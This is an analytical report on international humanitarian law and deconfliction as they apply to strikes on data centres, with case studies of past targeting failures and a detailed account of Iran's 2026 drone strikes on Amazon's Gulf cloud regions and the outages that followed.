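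The last two rows concern knock-on harm, which can be the largest effect of a strike on a cloud site. If a bank's app fails for a day, its customers are inconvenienced, which lawyers generally agree doesn't count. If the failure lasts long enough for people to go hungry, that harm does count. Lawyers haven't settled whether a civilian system's loss of function can ever count without physical consequences. Moffet and Travers favour a broad approach, pointing out that data centres may run software for transport, electricity and desalination, and that the law separately protects objects indispensable to civilian survival, such as water supplies. This is a serious concern in the Gulf, where most drinking water comes from desalination, though the harm would depend on whether staff could run a plant by hand after losing its cloud software.

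Attackers have to count only the harm they can foresee. Anyone planning to bomb a data centre that hosts a large public cloud can foresee that hospitals and banks probably use it, even without a customer list. An attacker who knows little about the tenants of such a building therefore has a weak claim that he could foresee little harm.

Backups reduce both the military advantage of an attack and the civilian harm, but seldom by the same amount. An army that expects an attack will probably keep a second copy of its software running elsewhere, whereas a small clinic may not. A strike could then interrupt the army's software for a few minutes but destroy all the clinic's records. An attacker might try to defeat the army's backups by hitting several zones at once. Australia and Belgium have declared that they judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, so they would count the combined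 effect. But hitting several zones also removes the civilians' backups, which increases the expected harm.

### Is data an object?

The servers in a data centre are plainly objects under the law of war, but states disagree about whether the data on them is too. The question matters if, for example, a strike burns the only copy of a country's pension records. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that only 11 states had addressed it in their published legal positions. Seven treat data as an object, two (Israel and Denmark) don't, and two want further study.

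Israel and Denmark rely on the ordinary meaning of "object" as something visible and tangible, which excludes data. They accept that an operation against data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The ICRC says it is unresolved whether data is an object, but argues that leaving essential civilian data such as medical, tax and bank records unprotected would defeat the law's purpose. Costa Rica takes a similar position.

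An explosion is an attack under any definition, so for a bombing, the dispute over whether data is an object changes only how much harm the commander must count. Biggio and Kastelic illustrate this with malware that makes a power grid fail and starts fires in two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. The attacker must count the damage to the civilian building and its machines either way, and must add the loss of the records if data is an object. Unlike the servers, records that have no copy can't be replaced.

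Treating data as an object could also limit the choice of weapon. When several targets would give a similar military advantage, an attacker must choose the one that puts civilians at least risk. Biggio and Kastelic argue that an attacker might therefore have to delete the military files in a cyber operation and leave the building standing. This would require access to those files, which few attackers can count on having.

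### Precautions by both sides

The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target before striking. Buzatu (2026) writes in *Bombing Clouds* that the law doesn't let an attacker hit a building first and find out later whether it served a military function. If doubt remains, the prevailing rule is to treat the site as civilian. The United States objected to that presumption in NATO's 2021 doctrine, but the Pentagon revised its manual in 2023 and now tells commanders to presume a site is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

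Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. If an army runs software at a shared cloud site, a warning gives it time to move that software, so an attacker who wants to interrupt the software will say that circumstances don't permit a warning. That argument is weaker when the aim is to destroy a training cluster, because the owner can't move thousands of chips in a few hours. A warning would let staff leave and give customers time to copy their records.

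Iran's public threats probably don't meet this standard. The Intercept reports that the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of regional facilities as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" on 11 March, ten days after the first strikes on Amazon. On 31 March, state media threatened a dozen or more American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. When a threat covers dozens of sites and gives no time of attack, workers can't know when to stay away.

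Defending states must take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military targets. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon that can be kept separate from Amazon's civilian sites. A state that has to share a building can at least avoid buildings that hold hospital or banking data. Moffet and Travers want physical separation to be the rule, and compare shared sites to a munitions factory in a residential area.

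Cloud companies usually separate their customers with software, which doesn't protect one customer's servers from a bomb aimed at another's. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers in private practice, says that many companies can't yet separate military and civilian work physically. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities they couldn't get from state-owned sites. The duty to separate military from civilian work covers only what is feasible, and Austria has declared that it applies this duty subject to the needs of national defence. A government with a plausible military reason for sharing facilities with civilians can therefore often defend its choice. Even if it fails to separate the two, the attacker must still follow the proportionality rule.

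### Iran's case for striking Amazon

Iran has given other reasons besides its stated aim of identifying the role of Amazon's sites. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the Revolutionary Guards cited the sites' support for American military and intelligence networks. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also argued that the US military had used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If that is true, the sites were making an effective contribution to military action.

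Several facts make the claim plausible. The Pentagon's Maven system runs on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI. Reports suggest that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, during the war, and Just Security presumes that Claude relied on Amazon's data centres. Armed forces have reason to run such software close to the fighting, because distance slows the response.

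None of this shows that American military work was done in the buildings Iran hit. Just Security cites a US rule requiring cloud contractors to store the Pentagon's data inside the United States, unless it is on Defense Department premises or an authorised official permits another location. Amazon's Gulf sites were not on American bases, so storing military data there would have needed that permission, and there is no public record of any. According to the analysis, classified data was particularly unlikely to be there.

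The storage rule doesn't fully disprove Iran's claim. It concerns where data is kept, and according to Just Security, American forces more probably used the Gulf sites to run AI than to store files, if they used them at all. The rule also doesn't cover other armed forces. Iran was at war with Israel, and its own attacks had brought the Emirates and Bahrain into the conflict. Military use of a site by any of those three countries could have made it a lawful target, though there is no public evidence of such use either.

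The legality of an attack depends on what the attacker knew at the time. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. If it didn't know, Iran broke the duty to verify its targets, even if an investigator later finds a military program on one of the servers. Iran's stated aim of identifying the sites' role makes its position worse, because it amounts to an admission that Iran didn't know what that role was. Iran could reply that it has secret intelligence and needn't publish it. Israel would find it hard to object, because it has made the same argument about its strikes in Gaza.

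RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. Lattimer notes that, under rulings of the International Criminal Court, an attack directed against civilians doesn't become lawful because it also served a military aim. Moffet and Travers conclude that the strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security reaches no verdict because too little information is public. On the evidence available, Iran's legal case fails for the two Emirati sites, though a finding of criminal guilt would need proof of what its commanders knew and intended. The Bahrain site is harder to judge because the March damage there may have come from a strike on something else nearby. In that case, the legality depends on what Iran was aiming at.

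The strikes in Tehran raise similar problems. Bank Sepah pays soldiers, and an army needs its payroll, but payroll is much less closely connected to the fighting than a targeting system is. The International Law Association's experts require a close connection between the object and the fighting, whereas under the Pentagon's manual the contribution need not be direct. Even under the manual, the attacker would have to show that delaying soldiers' pay offered a definite advantage. The general allegations against Sharif University don't show that its computing centre meets even the first part of the test.

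### Striking before a war

Before bombing a rival's training cluster in peacetime to stop a future AI capability, a state would need a legal right to use force at all. The UN Charter governs that question, which Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes sets aside. Article 2(4) forbids force against another state, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorise force against a threat to peace, but China and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, can each veto such a resolution.

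Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and allow self-defence only once an attack has begun. The United States, Britain and several other governments also allow it against an imminent attack. The classic standard comes from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Training an AI model takes months and threatens nobody during that time, so a strike on the training cluster would fail Webster's test.

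American and British government lawyers have since argued for a more flexible idea of imminence, which also considers how likely and severe the attack would be and whether the victim will have another chance to stop it. The best argument for a preventive strike rests on that last factor. The owner can copy a finished model to many sites, so the victim's last chance to stop it by force may be to strike the training cluster before training ends. If the finished system could disable the victim's defences within hours, a victim that waited for visible preparations might act too late.

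But even the flexible approach requires good evidence that the rival means to attack. A company's training run provides no such evidence, even if a strike would be the last chance to stop the rival from gaining the capability. Forecasts of what an unfinished model will be able to do are also uncertain, and the threatened state could still try negotiation or export controls. The self-defence argument is even weaker if the threatened state fears that the rival will lose control of its own system, because an accident that no government intends is hard to describe as an armed attack.

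The closest precedents are Israel's raids on nuclear reactors. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel's 2007 raid on a suspected reactor in Syria drew little protest, but this is weak evidence that other states approved, as supporters of preventive strikes sometimes claim, because Syria denied that the building was a reactor and Israel didn't admit to the raid until 2018. An attack on a training cluster would also be harder to justify than either raid, because most of what a cluster produces has civilian uses. Any state that claimed a right to bomb one would find it hard to deny that its rivals had the same right to bomb its own clusters.

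A valid claim of self-defence wouldn't by itself make the cluster a lawful target. The first bomb would start an armed conflict, so the attacker would also have to show that the building met the two-part test in Article 52(2) and that the civilian harm wouldn't be excessive. Intelligence that a rival will use a finished AI system in an attack next week would make the self-defence claim much stronger. By then, though, the obvious targets would be the sites running the system, and destroying the cluster that trained it might do nothing to stop the attack.

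## Deconfliction and how it fails

After approving a target, a commander still has to make sure that the attack won't hit or disrupt something else. The commander's staff therefore exchange information with the people the attack might affect, which armed forces call deconfliction. Deconfliction failed seriously twice in the first three days of the Iran war. American missiles struck a primary school on 28 February 2026, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down American fighters on 2 March.

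No deconfliction failure in a strike on a data centre has become public. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because the attackers of 2026 disclosed little, and a government is unlikely to announce that an ally wrecked its secret operation. The known failures involved an embassy, a hospital, an aid convoy and other targets, so any lessons for data centres are inferences.

Deconfliction covers five separate exchanges, each with its own partners.

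| Who or what could be harmed | Information to share | With whom | If nobody shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | Routes, times and identification codes | Allied pilots and air-defence crews, including the host country's | Allies shoot down their own aircraft |
| Protected sites | Location and present use | Target staffs, operations centres and crews | Forces attack a place they meant to spare |
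| Cyber and intelligence operations | Whether an agency is already inside the network | A few cleared officials in each agency | The attack destroys a source of intelligence |
| Users in allied and neutral states | Which foreign services depend on the site | The governments concerned, sometimes only afterwards | Services fail without warning and governments withdraw cooperation |
| Rival powers' forces and citizens | Area and time of the attack | The rival's armed forces, usually by hotline | The rival suffers deaths and may retaliate |

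### Aircraft and air defences

An air operations centre issues a daily plan that sets out where and when pilots will fly and which aircraft air-defence crews should expect. Military aircraft also carry a transponder that answers coded radio challenges, as part of a system called identification friend or foe. If a crew on the ground gets no valid answer, it has to use the aircraft's height, speed and course to judge whether the aircraft is hostile, perhaps within seconds.

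On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado returning from Iraq for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British defence ministry's inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The coalition's air headquarters knew that British aircraft were returning, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked this wider information. Ten days later, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

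US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three of its F-15E fighters in 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The command said all six crew members ejected safely. It didn't say who had the fighters' flight plans or why the Kuwaitis failed to recognise the aircraft, so the case doesn't yet show where the information stopped or what would prevent a repeat.

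The danger probably grows as a host country defends more sites. An attack on an enemy's data centres may prompt retaliation against the host's own, and each air-defence crew added to guard them also needs the coalition's flight plans.

### Protected sites and no-strike lists

A no-strike list records places that forces may not attack unless a review confirms that the site has lost its legal protection. Hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship are typical entries. Armed forces find many of these sites themselves, and aid organisations send the coordinates of others to a military liaison office. The list protects a site only if the site's entry is correct and reaches the people about to fire.

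An American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building was a Yugoslav military procurement office. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that July that an officer had located the office by a flawed method based on street addresses. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, but its location had never reached the people who kept the databases. Military headquarters in Europe and Washington reviewed the target using the same records, so they had no independent way to find the error.

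One intelligence officer suspected that the building wasn't the procurement office. He raised the question with colleagues working for the military command in Naples, but nobody stopped the mission. Within days, the Pentagon announced that the State Department would tell the intelligence agencies whenever an embassy moved, and that there would be new procedures for updating the no-strike databases. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

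An American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 and killed 42 people, even though the hospital was correctly recorded on the no-strike list. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to the American and Afghan authorities again four days earlier. Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and that a failure of the aircraft's electronic links kept them from receiving updates in flight. They were looking for a different building, which Afghan forces had asked them to attack, and mistook the hospital for it based on its appearance.

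About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the hospital was on it. The charity's call reached the Americans about 12 minutes into the attack. Headquarters took about another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. Central Command disciplined 16 people. It also had no-strike lists loaded onto aircraft before take-off, so crews no longer depend on a radio link for them, but this wouldn't prevent a headquarters from failing to compare two sets of coordinates.

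The Israeli drone strikes on a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza on 1 April 2024 followed a similar course. The American food charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli military's liaison office, and the plan said its staff would travel by car after delivering the aid. According to the Israeli army's inquiry, this information didn't reach the drone team, which thought it had seen gunmen and hit three cars in turn, killing seven aid workers. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's thermal camera couldn't detect it at night. Australia, which lost a citizen, sent the retired air chief marshal Mark Binskin to examine the inquiry, and he too found serious failures in how information was passed on. The army dismissed two officers, and Israel later set up a joint coordination body with aid groups at the headquarters responsible for Gaza.

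A hospital's cloud records are harder to protect than its building. Managers can send the building's coordinates to a liaison office, but they usually know only which cloud region holds their patient data, not which data centre. A commercial data centre may therefore be missing from a no-strike list even though several hospitals depend on it. The only protection for the hospitals' data is then the attacker's estimate of civilian harm, which the law requires whether or not the site is listed.

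### The school at Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45 am, an hour after the air strikes began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, puts the toll at more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon hasn't released its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously and deserves less confidence than the published findings on Kunduz.

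The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school had a separate entrance and a fence between it and the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

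American intelligence had therefore held the correct information for about seven years when Central Command drew up its targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command's officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence, the entrance and the pitch had appeared. If that age is right, old photographs can't be the whole explanation, because the images should have shown the school to anyone who examined them closely.

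Accounts differ on whether anyone received a warning. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that the databases carried warnings about severely outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff had expected Maven, the targeting software, to flag stale information. Both accounts could be true, because if commanders bypassed the warnings, staff later in the process might have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the data was current.

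Several later checks could still have caught the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison. Without it, reviewers who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt the target, much like the headquarters that checked the Belgrade target. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target that is optional under American procedure.

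The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's went from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews weren't compulsory, and the officials didn't claim that one would certainly have found the school. But a team mapping civilian life around a target might have looked at different evidence than an analyst confirming a military file. The school operated openly, and Semafor found a fair amount of public information about it.

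Sources disagree about whether AI caused the error. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* cites experts who thought that Maven had probably misidentified the school. Later evidence points to an old classification that people had failed to correct before Maven received it. Palantir, which makes the software, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Even so, speed probably contributed. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck so many targets at once that the United States alone reportedly needed about 1,000 for the first day. Commanders could have used the time saved to check doubtful files, but they used it to meet a demand for more strikes.

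Early accounts of the target conflicted. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base". An active base next door could explain an attack on the area, but it wouldn't make a separate building full of pupils a military objective. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). They said that the failure to verify the target in the Minab case "went beyond negligence".

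Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, though no independent test is public. The people who most needed the inquiry's findings may not have received them. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted the interviews with those involved in the strike to a handful of officers while other commanders were still attacking Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and one American official said that the inquiry was meant to replace it.

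The CIA's director explained the Belgrade error to Congress within eleven weeks. The Minab report was still unpublished in October, and Pentagon officials planned to hold it at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

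An outdated file on a data centre would be harder to correct than the one on Minab, because satellite images don't show a change of tenants as they do the school's fence and pitch. An analyst would need recent intelligence from inside the network or information from the operator, and might get neither before the strike.

### What five hand-offs do to a list

Even a list that starts out correct can lose entries on the way to the crew. Suppose that a coalition has 300 protected sites to record. Details of each pass from the site's owner to a liaison office, then to a national list, the coalition's shared list, the operations centre and finally the crew. If each of these five hand-offs keeps 98 per cent of the entries it receives, about 90 per cent (0.98^5) reach the crew. About 29 sites are then missing from the crew's list, although each hand-off lost only about six.

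The result depends heavily on the loss rate, which is invented here. If each hand-off kept 99 per cent of sites, about 15 would drop off the list, and at 95 per cent about 68 would. More hand-offs would also increase the losses. With ten hand-offs at 98 per cent, as might happen if several allies each maintained their own lists, about 55 sites would drop off.

The calculation also assumes that nobody restores a lost entry. If the operations centre compared the crew's list with the owners' original reports just before the mission and found nine out of ten missing sites, only about three of the 29 would stay lost. That one check would keep more sites on the list than halving the loss at every hand-off would. It has to use the original reports, because the previous office's copy would already lack any sites dropped earlier.

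In practice, losses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If a file fails to load, the crew may lose every entry at once, as the Kunduz crew did by leaving without the list. If each hand-off instead has a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole list, the average loss is still about 29 sites, but about nine missions in ten fly with a complete list and one flies with none. A missing list is easier to notice than 29 missing lines, so a rule that no aircraft leaves without the list would prevent much of the harm.

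A dropped entry can cause harm only if the site is near a target or someone mistakes it for one. If five of the 300 sites are in that position and entries are dropped independently, the chance that at least one of the five is missing from the crew's list is about 40 per cent. With 20 such sites, it is about 87 per cent. The chance of a wrongful strike is far lower, because other checks may prevent it.

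The arithmetic leaves out sites that were never on the list. If 30 of the 300 had no entry at the start, only about 244 would reach the crew and 56 would be unprotected. In Belgrade and Minab, the information was wrong at the source, so perfect hand-offs would still have passed on the error. Missing entries are probably a larger problem for data centres than failed hand-offs, since the hospital and bank systems they host may never have been on anyone's list.

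The Cove suggests keeping a record with each target of where the information about it came from. One of its draft procedures would require an operator to state the source of the data before the commander authorises a strike. Another would require staff to tag any AI recommendation that rests on a partner's data or on data of unknown origin. The tag would require extra documentation and a later review, but it wouldn't stop the strike. If CNN's account of Minab is right, a tag is too weak a safeguard against old intelligence, because commanders in a hurry went ahead despite the warnings in front of them.

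### Operations inside the same network

An intelligence agency may be reading an enemy's messages on a server that an air force wants to destroy. American planners are supposed to compare the military benefit of a strike with the intelligence that would be lost, a calculation called intelligence gain/loss. Only someone who knows about both operations can make this comparison. Agencies tell few people about their access, so the targeting staff may learn that a site is off limits but not why.

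The best-known conflict between agencies' operations involved a cyberattack that the agencies had discussed beforehand. The Washington Post reported in March 2010 that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up a website to attract extremists and learn about their plans. US commanders believed fighters were using it to prepare attacks on American troops in Iraq. In 2008, officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies argued over whether to close it. The CIA wanted to keep the site as a source of intelligence, but the military prevailed, and a Pentagon unit dismantled it.

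The attack also disrupted more than 300 other servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Some Saudi officials had known of the plan, but others were furious at losing a source of intelligence. The decision-makers in Washington had information about the website, so they chose to lose the source. The damage to the other servers was accidental, and their operators apparently had no warning. Two years later, officials still described the rules for such operations as unsettled.

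A bomb would make the same conflict worse, because it would end every intelligence operation that depended on the building's servers. In the invented coalition of Arden, Brevia and Corland, the source that Corland refused to reveal might have been inside the data centre. Corland could have asked for a delay without explaining why, and Arden might have mistaken this for political reluctance and attacked anyway. A trusted official with access to both countries' secrets could settle such a dispute without revealing the source to the whole targeting staff, but governments seldom give a foreigner that access.

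Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command had restricted even basic planning details that the American services normally share to coordinate operations. They attributed this to White House pressure to show that the war was going well. If they are right, an American cyber unit might not learn in time that the air force planned to destroy a building the unit was working in, even though both answer to the same defence secretary.

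### Users in allied and neutral states

In 2016, the United States had to decide whom to tell about Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's planned attack on Islamic State's online propaganda. Operators planned to take over the group's accounts, change the passwords and delete its material. Much of that material was on commercial servers in other countries, including European allies. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the CIA, the State Department and the FBI had wanted to notify those countries' governments, for fear of losing their help in intelligence and police work. The Pentagon argued that it could act without notice because the effects on the servers would be small.

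Officials knew from the start which countries were involved but found it hard to decide whether to tell them. The government told some of them in advance. The operation went ahead that November, but the group restored some of its material or moved it to new servers. The dispute over notification was still unresolved when the next administration took office. Cyber Command's partly declassified assessments also list deconfliction with other agencies among the operation's difficulties.

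The Glowing Symphony case applies only partly to a bombing. Deleting files on a server in Germany affects German territory, which gives Berlin a strong claim to be told. Bombing a data centre in an enemy's capital takes place on enemy territory, even if a German airline rents space there, so Berlin's claim is weaker. But the damage to the airline may be far greater than anything Glowing Symphony did to a hosting company, and Berlin could reasonably complain that a day's notice would have saved the airline's records.

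An attacker can give that notice in stages. Weeks before any strike, it can issue a general warning to foreign companies to keep copies of their data outside the enemy's country, without revealing a particular target. Allies whose essential services depend on one site may need a more specific message before the strike. Only this message requires the attacker to trust foreign officials with its plans, and it is more likely to leak. After the strike, the attacker can tell every affected government what it hit, so that their companies don't waste hours looking for a software fault.

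### Rival powers nearby

Deconfliction with a rival means disclosing the location of a planned attack to a government that may be helping the enemy. From 2015, when both were flying combat missions in Syria, the United States and Russia did this through a hotline between their headquarters. The aim was to avoid accidental clashes, and neither side had to approve the other's targets.

The hotline failed on 17 September 2016, when American, Australian, British and Danish aircraft attacked men fighting for the Syrian government, Russia's ally, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. The American-led investigation found that intelligence staff had misidentified the position and then given too little weight to signs that they were wrong. The coalition had called the Russians beforehand, but it told them that the strikes would be nine kilometres south of the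 airfield, a location to which they had no reason to object. The strikes were in fact three to six kilometres south of the airfield and nine kilometres south of the city.

Once the bombing began, the Russians knew whom the coalition was hitting. Their officer called the hotline but waited for his usual American contact instead of giving the message to whoever answered. During the 27-minute delay, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. It stopped the attack soon after receiving the message. The coalition confirmed at least 15 deaths, while Russia reported 62. The investigating officer recommended better sharing of intelligence among the staffs that identify targets. The delay on the hotline suggests that whoever answers should also be able to halt an attack, and that callers should know this.

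Rival powers might have people inside or near an enemy's data centre, such as Chinese engineers maintaining equipment or Russian advisers at a neighbouring headquarters. In the Syrian desert, the coalition could describe an area several kilometres wide without giving away much. In a city, an area that size may contain hundreds of buildings, so a vague notice wouldn't tell a Chinese company which engineers to withdraw, and an exact one could reach the enemy within minutes. An attacker that gave no warning might choose an hour when few engineers are likely to be at work, but it couldn't be sure the building was empty, and it would have to explain any deaths to Beijing or Moscow.

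## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon first reported the Iranian strikes on its Gulf data centres as a power fault. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), posted 38 notices about the two damaged regions in its public fault log between 1 March and 15 September 2026, 34 of them in the first 52 hours. After that AWS sent its updates privately to the customers affected, so the public record has little detail after the first three days. The notices are still the best evidence of what happened, although AWS, which wrote them, has a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

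### One zone on Sunday, two more on Monday

Most accounts date all three strikes to 1 March, but AWS's log supports that date for only one of them. AWS said that "objects" struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates at about 4.30 pm local time that Sunday and started a fire. It reported problems in the region some 20 minutes later, and traced them to a single availability zone about half an hour after that. A second Emirati zone and the first affected zone in Bahrain appear in the log within three minutes of each other, at about 10 am UAE time on Monday. AWS didn't give the times of those two strikes, so the drones may have hit some time before the power failed. But the second Emirati zone evidently kept working for about 17 hours after the first went down.

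AWS confirmed before dawn on Tuesday that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. The Stack pointed out that this confirmation came nearly 36 hours after the company's first notice.

The delay may have led some customers to move to a zone that failed the next morning. On Sunday evening AWS described the other two Emirati zones as working normally, and advised customers to restart their lost machines there or in another region. Iran was already firing at the Gulf states, so a cautious firm might have guessed what the "objects" were and moved abroad at once, but a firm that took the early notices at face value had little reason to go further than the next zone.

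### From fire to outage

At the first site, the fire department shut off both the public power supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire. Every server in the building stopped, including any that the strike hadn't damaged. AWS had to wait for the authorities' permission to turn the power back on.

AWS reported that water used to put out fires had also damaged some of the equipment. Wet electrical equipment has to dry and pass tests before anyone can safely switch it on, and servers overheat within minutes if the cooling isn't running. Engineers can't start restoring power or cooling until someone has checked that the damaged structure is safe to enter. Because these steps have to happen in order, a building can stay offline for a long time even if most of its servers would still run. On Monday evening AWS attributed the delay to the need to repair buildings, cooling and power,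 talk with local authorities and keep its staff safe.

Some of the failures spread through software. Many AWS products rely on its file storage service, S3, and its database, DynamoDB. When those two failed, the products that relied on them failed too, even where their own machines had power. The website customers use to manage their accounts also stopped working properly, at a time when they needed it to copy their data and leave.

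AWS therefore had its building crews work on restoring the sites while its programmers tried to make the services run without them. The programmers got results sooner. By Tuesday afternoon the website was working again, with some errors, and customers could store new files in S3 and read them back. Many older files remained unavailable, and AWS said that their full recovery depended on repairing the damaged sites.

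### Why one spare zone wasn't enough

S3 is designed to survive the complete loss of one availability zone, and AWS reported that it "continued to operate normally" after the first zone lost power on Sunday. Errors rose on Monday when the second zone failed.

A simplified example shows why losing the second zone did so much more harm than losing the first. Suppose a storage service cuts each file into nine coded pieces, puts three in each of three zones, and can rebuild the file from any six. If one zone fails, six pieces remain and the customer notices nothing. If two fail, only three remain and the file is unreadable. Keeping a full copy in every zone would survive the loss of two, but it would take three times the file's size in storage instead of one and a half times. AWS didn't describe its own scheme in the notices, but the symptoms fit one of this kind. New files could go entirely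 onto working equipment, while old ones still had pieces in the offline buildings.

Many databases keep three copies of each record, one per zone, and accept a change only when two copies agree. If two zones stop responding, the database can't determine whether their copies are destroyed or are cut off and recording different changes. The safe response is for it to stop accepting changes until engineers intervene. This may be why DynamoDB had shown no meaningful improvement by early Tuesday afternoon, when S3 was already recovering.

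Capacity was also short. After the first zone failed, customers moved to the other two, and AWS warned of delays in starting new machines. After the second failed, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, although those already running in the third zone mostly kept running.

In Bahrain, by comparison, Amazon lost only one zone in March. AWS restored the main control functions in the other zones within about eight and a half hours, and the region kept running for at least another four weeks. A second zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In both countries, the region withstood the loss of one zone but failed when a second was lost. The design worked as Amazon had promised, but it relied on zones failing independently, which they did not do under attack.

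### Banks, taxis and databases

The outage reached bank customers on Monday. *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (Khan, 2026) reported that customers couldn't use phone banking at Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic, or digital banking at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. *Banking app outages hit customers* (O'Donnell, 2026) also reported disruption at the taxi and delivery app Careem and two payment companies, Alaan and Hubpay.

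Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption and didn't directly link it to Amazon, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the Amazon outage had affected some banking operations. The timing supports this, because the reports of failed banking apps date from Monday, when the second zone went down, and a bank that had spread its software over several zones should have kept working on Sunday. But nobody has confirmed the link for each bank separately.

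None of the four banks is known to have published how long its app was down. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to a Czech article, Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. Its customers therefore lost the app for perhaps a day or two, but the damaged buildings were still out of use six months later.

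Firms that sell software to other businesses had a longer outage. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) records that its customers' systems in the Emirates were degraded on 2 March and that most of the underlying Amazon services were still offline the next day. Aiven, which runs databases for other companies, stopped creating new services in the region and recommended that customers move out. The database company MongoDB marked the incident as resolved on 3 September, but only to tidy its status page. It said in the same notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that the problem was continuing. An earlier update described customers' systems in Bahrain as not operating and those in the Emirates as significantly impaired.

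### Getting out

Customers leaving the damaged region could start new machines in another region if they had a backup there to load. The rest had to copy their data out while some of it was still accessible. AWS at first suggested moving to Europe, and later the United States or Asia as well, depending on how much delay a customer could accept and where the law allowed its data to go.

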